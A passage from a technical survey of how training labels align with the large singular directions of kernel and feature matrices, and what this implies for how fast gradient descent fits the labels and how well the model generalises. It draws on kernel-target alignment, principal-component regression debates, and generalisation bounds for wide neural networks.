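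In the last row, A is misleading in the opposite way. The labels lie wholly along the largest directions and no other row is easier to fit exactly, yet A is only 1/√10, or 0.32. As Cristianini and colleagues note, labels that lie exactly along the top eigenvector score λ_1/√(Σ λ_i²), and no labels can score higher. A low score can therefore mean that the labels are misaligned or just that the kernel has many large directions. Comparing the score with chance helps to distinguish the two. Coin-flip labels score Σ λ_i/(n√(Σ λ_i²)) on average, which is 0.003 for this kernel and 1,000 examples. So 0.32 is a hundred times the chance level and also the highest score possible. The count k(0.2) is also ambiguous here, because the individual singular vectors are arbitrary when eigenvalues are equal, and the count depends on which ones the software returns.

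### Centring and rescaling the features

In the toy table of canary, salmon, oak and rose, the largest direction is the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, which does not distinguish any item from any other but still affects kernel-target alignment. The alignment is 0.39 both for "is it an animal?", which lies wholly along the second direction, and for "can it fly?", which has half of its squared length along one of the two smallest directions. The flying label scores as high because three of the four items cannot fly, which gives the label a non-zero mean and puts a quarter of its squared length along the constant direction, whose eigenvalue is 7.

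Centring removes this effect by subtracting the mean from each feature and from the labels, which eliminates the constant direction. The scores become 0.90 for "is it an animal?" and 0.50 for "can it fly?". *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) uses the centred measure to combine multiple kernels into one. In its experiments, several algorithms based on this measure consistently beat a plain average of the kernels.

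The constant pattern can account for most of a label vector's squared length. For ±1 labels, its share is the square of their mean, so if 95% of the labels are +1, the share is 81%. If the labels are years that average 2000 and typically differ from that by 10, the share is 99.998%. Uncentred features often have a large direction close to the constant pattern, and such labels then look almost perfectly aligned even if the features cannot predict which examples have the higher values.

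Scaling one feature also changes the result. Recording "flies" as 10 instead of 1 raises the centred score for "can it fly?" from 0.50 to almost 1 and lowers the score for "is it an animal?" from 0.90 to 0.37. Whether real labels are aligned therefore depends on how the features are scaled as well as on the labels.

### Separable labels can be poorly aligned

Labels of +1 and −1 are linearly separable if some weight vector, of any size, gives every example an output with the correct sign. Alignment determines how large the weights have to be, because the weight needed along v_i is c_i/σ_i. If K is invertible, as it usually is for an overparameterised model, every labelling is linearly separable, including random ones, so real labels can be distinguished from random ones by their alignment but not by their separability.

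Imani and colleagues compared three sets of 1,024 features on 1,000 examples from the CT scan data, where the label is the position of a slice in the body. The sets were the hidden layer of a neural network, a layer of radial units (each responds to inputs near its own centre), and a sparse code learned without labels. A linear model could fit the training data perfectly on each set. Gradient descent reduced the training error fastest on the neural network's features, and test errors also differed between the sets. As τ increased, E(τ) fell quickly for the sparse code, somewhat less quickly for the radial units, and slowly for the neural network. This shows that alignment varies between equally expressive features, but not that labels align with features that weren't fitted to them, since the network's features came from training on the labels.

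### Ten real tasks

*Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* computed k(0.1) for three regression tasks and seven binary classification tasks. Five tasks use the dataset's original features, such as pixel values or audio measurements. The other five use features from networks already trained on different data, either ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, or BERT, a language model. The last column of the table gives k(0.1) as a percentage of the number of directions with non-zero singular values. Coin-flip labels would give about 99%.

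| Task | Features | Examples | Non-zero directions | k(0.1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan: position of a slice | original | 10,000 | 372 | 12 | 3% |
| Song: release year | original | 10,000 | 91 | 6 | 7% |
| Bike sharing: rentals per hour | original | 10,000 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| MNIST: two digits | original | 12,665 | 580 | 2 | 0.3% |
| USPS: two digits | original | 2,199 | 257 | 2 | 0.8% |
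| CIFAR-10: airplane or automobile | ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 513 | 7 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100: beaver or dolphin | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 513 | 7 | 1% |
| STL-10: airplane or bird | ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 513 | 2 | 0.4% |
| XED: positive or negative emotion | BERT | 6,525 | 769 | 231 | 30% |
| AG News: world or sports | BERT | 10,000 | 769 | 40 | 5% |

All ten label vectors are far from random, and in seven tasks fewer than ten directions are enough. But the emotion labels need 231, about a hundred times as many as the digit labels.

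The count has two weaknesses as evidence for premise 2. First, all ten tasks have more examples than features, so none of the models is overparameterised. Second, the count leaves out the part of the labels that the features cannot express, which could be large. With 6,525 sentences and 769 features, for example, only about 12% of a random label vector's squared length would lie in the span of the features.

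The other weakness is that the labels' mean may account for much of the alignment. The feature matrices include a constant column, and the paper does not state whether it centred the labels of the regression tasks. If it did not, the small count for song years may mostly reflect that all the years are close to 2000. The problem is clearer in the paper's check on all ten MNIST digits, which labels each digit's images +1 and all others −1, and finds k(0.1) = 1 every time. All ten label vectors share one feature matrix and hence one first direction. At least 99% of the expressible part of each vector lies along this direction, so whatever distinguishes one digit from another must be in the remaining 1%. The main thing the ten vectors share is that about nine labels in ten are −1, which alone puts about 64% of their squared length along the constant pattern. Tasks with two classes of similar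 size are less exposed to this effect, so their small counts are better evidence.

The penalty the paper adds for unlabelled data relies on this alignment. On pairs of digits, it raised the average accuracy of a model trained on MNIST and tested on USPS from 83.8% to 89.0%.

### Signal and noise in kernel directions

Real labels contain noise, which affects these counts. *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces* (Braun, Buhmann and Müller, 2008) splits the label vector into a signal g and noise. The signal lists the average label for each input, which with two classes is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1.

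The eigenvectors of K depend only on the inputs, so independent label noise spreads roughly evenly over all of them. This means k(0.1) can be large even if the signal is simple. Suppose the signal lies along five directions and noise accounts for 10% of the squared length of y. Leaving out less than 1% of the squared length then requires about 90% of all directions. Noise may be one reason why the emotion labels need so many, since people often disagree about the emotion in a sentence.

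Braun and colleagues proved that, after scaling by the number of examples, the component of the signal g along u_i is at most a constant times the eigenvalue, plus a small error. The theorem requires a bounded kernel and a signal obtained by smoothing another function with the kernel. Smoothing multiplies each component by its eigenvalue, so this condition already assumes most of the alignment. The theorem adds that the alignment also holds in a finite sample, which is not obvious because a sample gives poor estimates of the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. If the kernel is continuous, the condition excludes any signal that jumps, such as a correct label that switches at a class boundary.

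Whether real tasks are close enough to this condition is an empirical question. Braun and colleagues took 13 benchmark classification datasets, some real and some synthetic, and used a Gaussian kernel, which treats examples as less similar the farther apart they are. They found where the squared label components drop to an even noise floor, and ran ordinary least squares, with no penalty, on only the directions before that point. If those directions had missed much of the signal, the test error would have been well above that of a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier that uses all directions with a tuned penalty.

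| Dataset | Leading directions kept | Test error, least squares on them | Test error, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 2 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Heart | 4 | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| Diabetes | 9 | 23.6% | 23.5% |
| Banana | 24 | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Ringnorm | 36 | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Splice | 92 | 13.8% | 10.9% |
| Image | 272 | 4.2% | 3.0% |

On ten of the 13 datasets, the simpler method kept between 2 and 24 directions and came within one percentage point of the support vector machine. On the other three, ringnorm, splice and image, it kept more directions but was between 1.2 and 2.9 points worse.

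Braun and colleagues used the labels to choose the kernel width for each dataset from 20 candidates. This favours kernels that happen to align with the training labels. Cristianini and colleagues showed that such a choice can mislead when it is very flexible. They reweighted every eigenvector of a linear kernel to match the labels of part of a breast cancer dataset. When they used 80% of the examples, alignment on the held-out 20% rose from 0.09 to 0.22. When they used only 20%, alignment rose from 0.07 to 0.27 on those examples but fell from 0.08 to 0.03 on the held-out 80%. Choosing one width out of 20 leaves far less room for this kind of error, and the test errors in the table come from examples outside the training set.

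### The dispute over principal-component regression

Statisticians were debating premise 2 long before anyone trained an overparameterised network. Principal-component regression keeps the large directions of the feature matrix and drops the rest without using the labels. *On principal components regression with hilbertian predictors* (Jones and Artemiou, 2020) traces one objection to David Cox, who argued in 1968 that there is no obvious reason why the first few components should correlate with the response better than the last few.

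*A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives examples in which low-variance components matter for prediction. In a chemical engineering problem with nine variables, the eighth component was important but accounted for only 0.06% of the variance. In a forecast of the monsoon's onset from ten weather variables, the three most important components were the eighth, the second and the tenth. An economic example with six variables needed components that accounted for 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance.

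His last example shows how this can happen. Airports need to predict the height of the cloud base, which depends on humidity near the ground. This humidity is measured by the difference between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. In data from Cardiff airport for 1966 to 1973, the difference was roughly the last principal component and had 0.4% of the variance, but it was easily the best predictor.

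The same problem would be hard for gradient descent. If two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, 99.5% of their variance lies along their sum and 0.5% along their difference. The eigenvalue for the difference is therefore about 200 times smaller, and gradient descent needs about 200 times as many steps to fit a pattern along that direction to the same degree. People chose these features because they were relevant, but the relevant pattern, their difference, still lies along a small direction.

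Jolliffe was responding to statisticians, including Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, who he says thought small components were unlikely to matter because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". His examples show that small components sometimes matter, but they don't show how often.

In 2007, Bing Li conjectured that if the covariance of the features and the linear relation between features and response are chosen independently at random, the first principal component tends to have the highest correlation with the response. Artemiou and Li (2009) proved a version of this in *On Principal Components and Regression*. For any two components, the one with the larger variance is more likely than not to have the higher squared correlation with the response.

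The reason is short. If the response is a linear function of the features plus noise, with true weight β_i along the ith principal direction, then the squared correlation between the response and that component is proportional to λ_iβ_i², where λ_i is the component's variance. If the weights have no preferred direction, β_i and β_j are typically of similar size, so the larger λ usually wins. Liqiang Ni found the exact probability in 2011. For fixed variances, Jones and Artemiou give it as

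P(component i correlates more strongly than j) = (2/π) · arctan √(λ_i/λ_j).

This is 50% for equal variances, 70% if one variance is four times the other, and 94% if it is 100 times as large.

If the weights are random and of equal typical size, the labels' expected squared component along u_i is proportional to σ_i². With eigenvalues 100 and 1, the expected squared components split 99% to 1%, as in the favourable row of the first table. So labels align with the large directions on average if the true relation is linear and its weights are unrelated to the variances.

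That assumption is open to doubt, however. It cannot hold for every choice of units, because if the weights have no preferred direction when we measure a temperature in degrees Celsius, they have one when we measure it in thousandths of a degree. The cloud-base example also violates it, because the weight along the difference of the two temperatures is much larger than the weight along their sum. By the formula, when the variances are 200 times apart, the label has a probability of about 5% of varying more along the low-variance direction.

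Jones, Artemiou and Li (2020), in *On the predictive potential of kernel principal components*, extended the result to non-linear features and checked it on 140 real datasets from a statistical software package, a textbook and a public archive, excluding those with categorical predictors. For each dataset they computed the correlation between the response and each of the first five kernel components. The first component generally had a considerably stronger correlation than the others, and the correlations tended to fall with rank, though there were many exceptions. Because they compared only the first five components, their results don't measure how often one of the last components matters, as in Jolliffe's examples.

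Another result in favour of the usual practice is Hall and Yang's 2010 proof, reported by Jones and Artemiou, that keeping the components with the largest variance minimises the worst-case error when nothing is known about how the response relates to the components. This is a reason to choose the large components under ignorance, whether or not real labels favour them. By contrast, Smith and Artigue (2019), in *The Principal Problem with Principal Components Regression*, argue that the method's failings are magnified when there are many candidate variables, which is the setting where people use it most. One way this can happen is that adding many correlated variables that are irrelevant to the response creates large directions that are irrelevant too.

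### Candidate reasons for alignment

The random model shows that alignment is unsurprising under one assumption about weights. Three other explanations refer to how real data arise.

One possible explanation is that inputs and labels have common causes. If a hidden factor affects many features, it produces a large singular direction, as being an animal does in the toy table. If the same factor also determines the label, the label lies along that direction. Bing, Bunea and colleagues (2020) study a model in which a few unobserved factors generate both the features and the response. They prove bounds on the prediction error of principal-component regression when the number of components is chosen from the data. These bounds assume that the model is right, which nobody has shown for the tasks measured above, so this explanation of their alignment remains a conjecture.

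It is also incomplete, because the factor behind the label must account for much of the variation in the features. Cloud-base height and the two temperatures all depend on the moisture of the air, but warmth accounts for most of the variation in the temperatures. In photographs, lighting affects nearly every pixel but is usually unrelated to what the picture shows.

Clustered data would also produce alignment. Suppose 100 examples fall into ten groups of ten, and the similarity of two examples is 0.9 within a group, 0 between groups, and 1 for an example with itself. The kernel matrix then has ten eigenvalues of 9.1, whose eigenvectors are constant within each group, and 90 eigenvalues of 0.1, whose eigenvectors describe differences within groups. Any labels that are the same throughout each group lie entirely along the top ten directions. If these labels are ±1, yᵀK⁻¹y is 11, compared with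 an average of 901 for coin flips. Their kernel-target alignment is 0.32, so ordinary clusters can produce the misleading case in the first table.

The algebraic result is certain only if the labels follow the clusters. In the example by Imani and colleagues with two clusters on a circle, a boundary that ran through both clusters put most of the label along the smaller direction. Marreddy and Liu's assumption that similar inputs have similar labels excludes such boundaries. Braun and colleagues' results support this assumption for most of their datasets, where a few smooth patterns predicted the labels about as well as a full kernel method. They did not test whether the inputs form clusters, and labels that vary smoothly over unclustered inputs would give the same result.

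The remaining explanation is that people choose features to suit the task. If nine of ten features, all scaled to length 1, each have a dot product of at least 0.99 with a label vector of length 1, then the top direction holds at least 88% of the label's squared length. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* simulated this with a random label vector for 1,000 examples, nine noisy copies of it as features, and one feature of pure noise. When the copies were accurate, the label lay almost entirely along the top two directions.

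This explanation has the most direct evidence, because Braun and colleagues changed the features of a dataset and kept the labels. The task in the splice dataset is to predict whether the middle of a DNA string is a splice site, a point where a coding region begins or ends. The original data encode the four letters A, C, G and T as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a Gaussian kernel treats C and G as more similar than A and T, for no biological reason. When Braun and colleagues replaced each number with four binary features, one per letter, the number of relevant directions fell from 87 to 11 and the test error fell from 12.9% to 7.6%. A kernel designed for DNA, which gives extra weight to longer matching stretches, reduced the error to 5.5% but needed 29 directions, so fewer directions do not always mean better predictions.

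The choice of datasets also contributes to alignment. A task usually becomes a benchmark after someone has found features that predict its labels, so labels probably align better in benchmarks than in general. Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, warn that classical machine-learning datasets tend to have well-behaved labels, which can produce spurious correlations. They instead constructed artificial labels along each eigenvector of a kernel matrix in turn, and the error on new data increased from the top eigenvectors to the trailing ones.

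## Bounds on test error from label alignment

Label alignment is a property of the training examples, while premise 3 is about new ones. Most proofs that connect the two use the same argument. Labels along large singular directions can be fitted with small weights. The class of models with small weights is too limited to fit many training examples by luck, so a model in it that does fit them will probably predict new examples well too. These proofs assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

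### From small weights to small test error

The usual measure of how limited a class of models is, the Rademacher complexity, starts by replacing the n training labels with coin flips ε_1, …, ε_n, each +1 or −1. For each set of flips, we pick the model in the class F whose outputs agree with them best, and then average that agreement over all possible flips:

R(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of Σ ε_j f(x_j) ].

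A class that can reproduce every pattern of ±1 has a complexity of at least 1, and a class with a single model has a complexity of 0. A standard theorem then covers every model in the class at once. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the model's output, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test loss ≤ training loss + 2R(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the last term is about 0.05.

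For linear models with weights w of norm at most B, the sum Σ ε_j f(x_j) equals the dot product of w with Σ ε_jφ_j, where φ_j is the jth row of Φ, so its maximum is B times the length of Σ ε_jφ_j. The ε_j are independent random signs, so the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, leaving an average of Σ‖φ_j‖². If no row is longer than ρ, R(F) is at most Bρ/√n, however many features there are.

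Gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, whose norm is √(yᵀK⁻¹y). Substituting this norm for B bounds the test loss by 2ρ√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) plus small terms. One of these terms is needed because B should be chosen before seeing the labels.

The clustered dataset from the previous section had 100 examples in ten groups, with similarity 0.9 within a group. Labels that are constant within each group give yᵀK⁻¹y = 11, so the main term is 2√(11/100) = 0.66. For coin-flip labels, yᵀK⁻¹y averages 901 and the main term is about 6, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 examples in the same ten groups, yᵀK⁻¹y stays at about 11 for the constant labels, and the main term falls to 0.21.

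The bound is loose even for the aligned labels. On a new member of a group, the minimum-norm model trained on the 100 examples outputs 0.99 times the group's label, so it makes no classification errors.

### A very wide ReLU network

Arora and colleagues extended this argument to a neural network. Their network has one hidden layer of m units and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ a_r max(0, w_r · x),

where max(0, ·) is the ReLU activation. The output weights a_r are random signs that never change. Gradient descent on the squared error trains only the w_r, which start at small random values. All inputs have length 1. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel matrix of this network, which they call H, has the entries

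H_jk = s(π − arccos s)/(2π), where s = x_j · x_k.

The diagonal entries are all ½, so the eigenvalues of H add up to n/2.

The first step is to show that the features hardly change. The gradient of the output with respect to w_r is proportional to x if the unit is active on x and 0 otherwise, so the features change only when a unit switches on or off. Each w_r moves by a distance of order n/(√m λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H. If m is large enough, this distance is tiny compared with the starting weights, so very few units switch and the kernel matrix stays close to H throughout training.

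Next, they show that the network trains almost like a linear model with kernel matrix H, so its weights move about as far as that model's would. Their total distance from the starting point is at most √(yᵀH⁻¹y) plus small terms. Although each unit moves less as m grows, there are more units, and the total doesn't depend on m.

The last step bounds the Rademacher complexity of all networks within a distance B of the starting weights. It is about B/√(2n), as in the linear calculation with ρ² = ½. The theorem follows:

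test loss ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + a term of order √(log(n/(λ_min δ))/n).

For labels of ±1, the same expression bounds the share of new examples that the network misclassifies.

For random ±1 labels, with each sign equally likely, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λ_i. Because the eigenvalues add up to n/2, this sum is at least 2n, so the typical bound is about 2 or more and gives no information. If the labels instead lie entirely along one eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the main term of the bound is √(2/λ), which is below 0.1 only when λ is above 200. With 10,000 examples the eigenvalues add up to 5,000, so fewer than 25 directions can have eigenvalues that large.

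The bound is also very sensitive to directions with small eigenvalues. If 1% of the squared label length lies along directions with eigenvalue 0.01, that part alone raises the bound to 1.4, even if the other 99% is perfectly aligned.

### Which functions the bound covers

yᵀH⁻¹y depends on the sample, but for some tasks it stays below a fixed limit as the sample grows, and then the bound shrinks as 1/√n. Arora and colleagues proved this for labels of the form y = α(β · x)^p, where p is 1 or an even number. In that case √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p|α|‖β‖^p. For a linear function with α = 1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the main term falls to 0.1 at 1,800 examples. For the eighth power it takes 64 times as many, about 115,000. Sums of such functions are covered too, because the limits on √(yᵀH⁻¹y) add up.

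The list omits the cube because, when H is expanded in powers of s, the only odd power is s itself. This kernel therefore gives no weight to part of a cubic function, and for cubic labels yᵀH⁻¹y keeps growing as the sample grows. A task can have simple, noise-free labels and still be badly aligned with a particular architecture's kernel.

### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR

Arora and colleagues took the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR, with 10,000 training and 2,000 validation images for each dataset. The network had 10,000 hidden units, and they ran gradient descent on the full training set until the loss converged. They trained on true labels, random labels, and the worst labels for this kernel, which they took from the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue. As the theory predicts, training on the worst labels was extremely slow.

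To test the bound, they replaced a growing portion of the labels of both training and test images with random binary labels. The quantity √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) rose with this portion and almost matched the trend of the test error.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test error had to rise. If a portion p of the test labels are coin flips, no classifier can expect an error below p/2. Any quantity that increases with label noise would have ranked the mixtures in the same order. The experiment establishes that yᵀH⁻¹y detects label noise, but not that alignment causes good predictions or that yᵀH⁻¹y can identify the easier of two clean tasks.

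A large yᵀK⁻¹y does not predict poor generalisation, because an upper bound on test error can be large even when the error itself is small. In the wavelet experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the solution with the larger norm had the smaller test error.

The theorem on training error also requires the width m to be at least of order n⁷/λ_min⁴, with additional factors that depend on the required precision. For 10,000 examples, n⁷ is 10²⁸. The experiments used 10,000 units, so the theorem did not guarantee the agreement they showed.

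### Information and nuisance directions

Much of that width is needed to fit the labels along the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks*, avoid this by stopping training earlier. They choose a cut-off α for the singular values of the Jacobian. The left singular vectors with singular values above α span the information space, and the rest span the nuisance space. Training lasts for a time of order 1/α², which is long enough to fit the part of the labels in the information space but not the part in the nuisance space.

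They first illustrate the idea with a linear model that has 200 examples, 500 features and a true signal in only five directions, with noise added to both features and labels. The test error fell quickly and then slowly rose. When they split the error in two, the fall came from the information space and the rise from the nuisance space.

Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and several outputs, one per class. Leaving out small terms, it bounds the share of misclassified examples by

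2‖y_N‖/√n + (12b√q/√n) · (‖w_I‖ + (Γ/α)‖y_N‖).

Here y_N is the part of the label vector in the nuisance space, q is the number of classes, b limits the slope of the activation function, and Γ sets the length of training. The vector w_I holds the weights c_i/σ_i that fit the labels along the information directions, so its squared norm is Σ c_i²/σ_i² over those directions.

The first term is the bias, the error from label components that training leaves unfitted. The second is the variance, which grows with how far the weights move. The equation for a single direction bounds the nuisance part of that distance. After t steps the weight along v_i is at most ηtσ_i|c_i|. If ηt = Γ/α² and σ_i is below α, this is at most Γ|c_i|/α, however small σ_i is. In the bound for full training, this weight is |c_i|/σ_i, which grows without bound as σ_i shrinks.

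Placing the cut-off below the smallest singular value removes the bias, and the theorem then gives a bound of the same form as Arora and colleagues'. A higher cut-off increases the bias but reduces the variance and the required width.

The required width is of order Γ⁴ log n/(ζ⁴ᾱ⁸), where ᾱ is a rescaled cut-off and ζ is a precision setting that adds at least 12ζ to the bound. The width no longer depends on the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, and depends on n only through log n. Oymak and colleagues compare this with n⁸/λ_min⁶, which they take to be the width Arora and colleagues need.

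The contrast is clearest when the data form tight clusters, with q classes of C clusters each and nearly identical inputs within each cluster. λ_min is then close to zero, so a required width that depends on 1/λ_min grows without limit as the clusters tighten. Under the new analysis, the required width depends on q⁸C⁴ and on how distinct the cluster centres are, but not on n. The labels lie entirely in the information space, and the error shrinks as √(q²C/n).

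These widths are still far larger than those used in practice. Keeping the terms 12ζ and 2e^(−Γ) each below 0.1 requires ζ below 1/120 and Γ of about 3. As ᾱ cannot exceed 1, the formula then gives more than 10¹¹ hidden units for 10,000 examples, before accounting for an unspecified constant. With the same settings, another term in the bound is at least 108/√n, which is above 1 at that sample size. The theorem greatly improves how the required width scales with n, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee for any network that people train.

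### Measurements on ResNet20

Oymak and colleagues also measured the two spaces in ResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters. They trained it with squared error on 9,999 CIFAR-10 images of automobiles, airplanes and birds. With three outputs per image, the label vector has about 30,000 entries. They defined the information space as the span of the top 50 singular vectors of the Jacobian, and computed it before and after training. In one run they changed half of the training labels to a different class at random.

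| Training run | Jacobian | Share of label norm in the information space | Share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, stochastic gradient descent | before training | 0.724 | 52% |
| | after training | 0.987 | 97% |
| Clean labels, Adam | before training | 0.702 | 49% |
| | after training | 0.997 | 99% |
| Half the labels corrupted, stochastic gradient descent | before training | 0.587 | 34% |
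| | after training | 0.751 | 56% |

The paper reports ratios of norms, as in the third column. The ratios for the information and nuisance spaces do not sum to 1, but their squares do, because the two parts are at right angles. In the first row, for example, the ratios are 0.724 for the information space and 0.690 for the nuisance space. The squared ratio, often called the energy, is the one to compare with the shares of squared label length in earlier sections.

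Fifty random directions would hold about 0.2% of the label energy, so every row is far above chance. But a model can account for a third of the energy without using the images, by outputting ⅓ everywhere, because each label has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other two. This constant pattern also inflated the MNIST counts in the previous section. If the information space contains this pattern, the untrained network's top 50 directions hold about 29% of the remaining energy, which is the part that distinguishes the classes.

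The same arithmetic applies to the corrupted labels. An image of an automobile keeps its label with probability ½ and gets each wrong label with probability ¼. The average labels for each class account for 37.5% of the energy, with 33.3% from the constant pattern and 4.2% from the class differences. The other 62.5% is noise that the image does not predict. Before training, the information space held 34% of the energy, which is what we would expect if it contained the constant pattern, the same 29% of the class differences as before, and almost none of the noise.

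After training, the large directions held 56%, far more than the predictable part of the labels. They had therefore absorbed roughly 30% of the noise, whereas 50 directions fixed before the corruption would hold well under 1% of it. The paper's summary, that label noise falls on the nuisance space, is right for the untrained network but only partly right for the trained one. Strong alignment with a Jacobian computed after training can come from memorised labels, so it is not by itself evidence that the network will generalise.

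The course of training agrees better with the theory. With clean labels, the error on both training and test images fell quickly along the information space and slowly along the nuisance space. With half the labels corrupted, the test error was lowest after about 100 passes through the data and then rose, and the rise came from the nuisance space of the Jacobian at that point. In repeats with 25%, 75% and 100% of the labels corrupted, test error and the nuisance share of the labels both increased with the corruption. As with the MNIST and CIFAR mixtures, the noise causes both increases.

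The theorem does not cover ResNet20, which has many layers, but the theorem's bias term gives a sense of scale. This term is twice the nuisance share of the norm. For the clean labels, the untrained network's Jacobian gives 2 × 0.690 = 1.38, which is not a useful bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The trained network's Jacobian gives 0.32.

Oymak and colleagues argue that the better figure can be used because a second version of their theorem allows any starting weights. This version replaces the labels with the initial error, which is the difference between the network's first outputs and the labels. That is reasonable for weights pretrained on other data. They also suggest applying it part-way through training on the same data, but the argument fails there because the Rademacher bound requires a class of models that does not depend on the sample. For example, a network that has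 already memorised random labels has no remaining error on them, so the bound would put its test error close to zero.

This case shows why we cannot simply replace the starting kernel with the final one in these bounds.

### Directions on which many examples agree

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) gives a different argument for premise 3, based on individual training examples. The gradient is a sum with one term per example. Suppose the fit to each of two examples can be improved equally well by moving the parameters in either of two directions, and one of these directions is shared by both examples. The summed gradient is then twice as large in the shared direction as in either of the others. Gradient descent therefore changes the parameters most in directions that help many examples at once.

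In a linear model, this is the same as fitting large singular directions with which the labels are aligned. The squared singular value σ_i² is the sum, over all examples, of the squared component of φ_j along v_i. If every φ_j has length at most 1, each example contributes at most 1, so a direction with σ_i² = 200 needs at least 200 examples that share it. The labels must also follow the pattern u_i, because the first gradient step moves the weight along v_i in proportion to σ_ic_i, and otherwise the examples' gradients cancel.

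The squared length of the first gradient, summed over all examples, is yᵀKy, the numerator of kernel-target alignment. This equals the sum of the dot products between the gradients of all pairs of examples, including each example with itself. Chatterjee points out that for m gradients of equal length, this sum is proportional to m if they are at right angles and to m² if they are identical. Loss therefore falls much faster when the examples' gradients point in similar directions.

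Algorithmic stability connects label alignment to test error. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model. Such a model predicts a training example about as well as it would have if that example had been new, so training error and test error must be close. A change along a direction shared by many examples would still happen if any one of them were removed, but a change that only one example supports would not happen without that example.

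*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model on four training examples and one test example. Each example has its own feature, which matches its label of +1 or −1. In the "real" dataset, a sixth feature matches the label of every example, and in the "random" dataset this feature is always 0.

| | "Real" data | "Random" data |
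|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of K | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Weight on the shared feature after training | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output on the test example, times its label | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output on a training example if it is removed from training, times its label | 0.75 | 0 |

Both models fit the four training labels exactly. In the real data, the labels lie along the direction with eigenvalue 5, and removing an example from the training set lowers the model's output on that example only from 1 to 0.75. In the random data, the same removal lowers the output from 1 to 0.

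Chatterjee tested the hypothesis by training a network with a single hidden layer of 2,048 units on MNIST, with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. Every version reached 100% training accuracy. Training took longer when more labels were shuffled, and the network learned the images with correct labels before those with wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme per-example gradients for each weight in every batch of 100 before adding them up, so that one or two examples could not change a weight much. When the clipping covered at least the two largest and two smallest gradients, training accuracy never exceeded the share of images with correct labels, at any noise level. With 25% of the labels shuffled, for example, that share is about 77.5%. The network also overfitted more slowly as the clipping increased.

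Because this experiment intervenes on the mechanism, it is better evidence of cause than a correlation between alignment and test error. However, it used small fully connected networks on an easy dataset, and it clipped gradients weight by weight, not along singular directions. Heavy clipping also made both training and test accuracy fall late in training. A more direct measurement compared the gradients of correctly and wrongly labelled images, on a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights. The paper described the difference in the first ten steps as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". The stability argument is informal and gives no numerical bound on test error.

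### A bound without probability

The proofs so far use probability to make new examples resemble old ones. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, remove it from the main argument. Consider two minimum-norm solutions with the same features. The first, w_old, fits the training examples. The second, w_all, fits the training examples and the new ones together. They prove that

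mean squared error of w_old on the new examples ≤ D² · (‖w_all‖² − ‖w_old‖²).

The proof uses the difference w_all − w_old. Since w_all gives the correct labels on the new examples, the output of this difference is the error of w_old there. The difference gives 0 on every training example, because both solutions fit them. D² is the largest mean squared output on the new inputs of any weight vector of length 1 that gives 0 on all the training inputs, so the mean squared error of w_old is at most D² times the squared length of the difference. Since w_old is at right angles to the difference, by Pythagoras that squared length is the growth in squared norm from w_old to w_all.

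If no feature vector is longer than ρ, D² is at most ρ². For a single new example, D is the distance from its feature vector to the span of the training rows, and the inequality becomes an equality.

We can check this on the toy table of canary, salmon, oak and rose by adding a dog, which grows and moves but has none of the other properties. D² is then 8/21, or about 0.38.

| Training labels | Label of the dog | Output for the dog | Squared error | Squared norm before and after adding the dog |
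|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals +1, plants −1 | +1 | ⅔ | 0.11 | 1.33 → 1.63 |
| Animals +1, plants −1 | −1 | ⅔ | 2.78 | 1.33 → 8.63 |
| Canary and oak +1, salmon and rose −1 | +1 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 → 6.63 |

In the first row, the new label fits the pattern of the old ones, so adding it hardly raises the norm. The second row has the same well-aligned training labels, but the prediction is badly wrong because the dog's label breaks the pattern. Alignment on the training set can't rule this out, so premise 3 needs the assumption that new labels follow the same pattern.

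The argument uses probability only to make that assumption precise. Suppose examples come independently from one source, and some weight vector w* fits all of them exactly. As examples arrive one at a time, the squared minimum norm rises but never exceeds ‖w*‖², so the average increase over n examples is at most ‖w*‖²/n. Raginsky and Recht conclude that for some sample size up to n, the expected squared error on new data is at most ρ²‖w*‖²/n. The square root of this bound shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as in the bound for the wide network. With noisy labels, usually no such w* exists, and the norm can keep growing.

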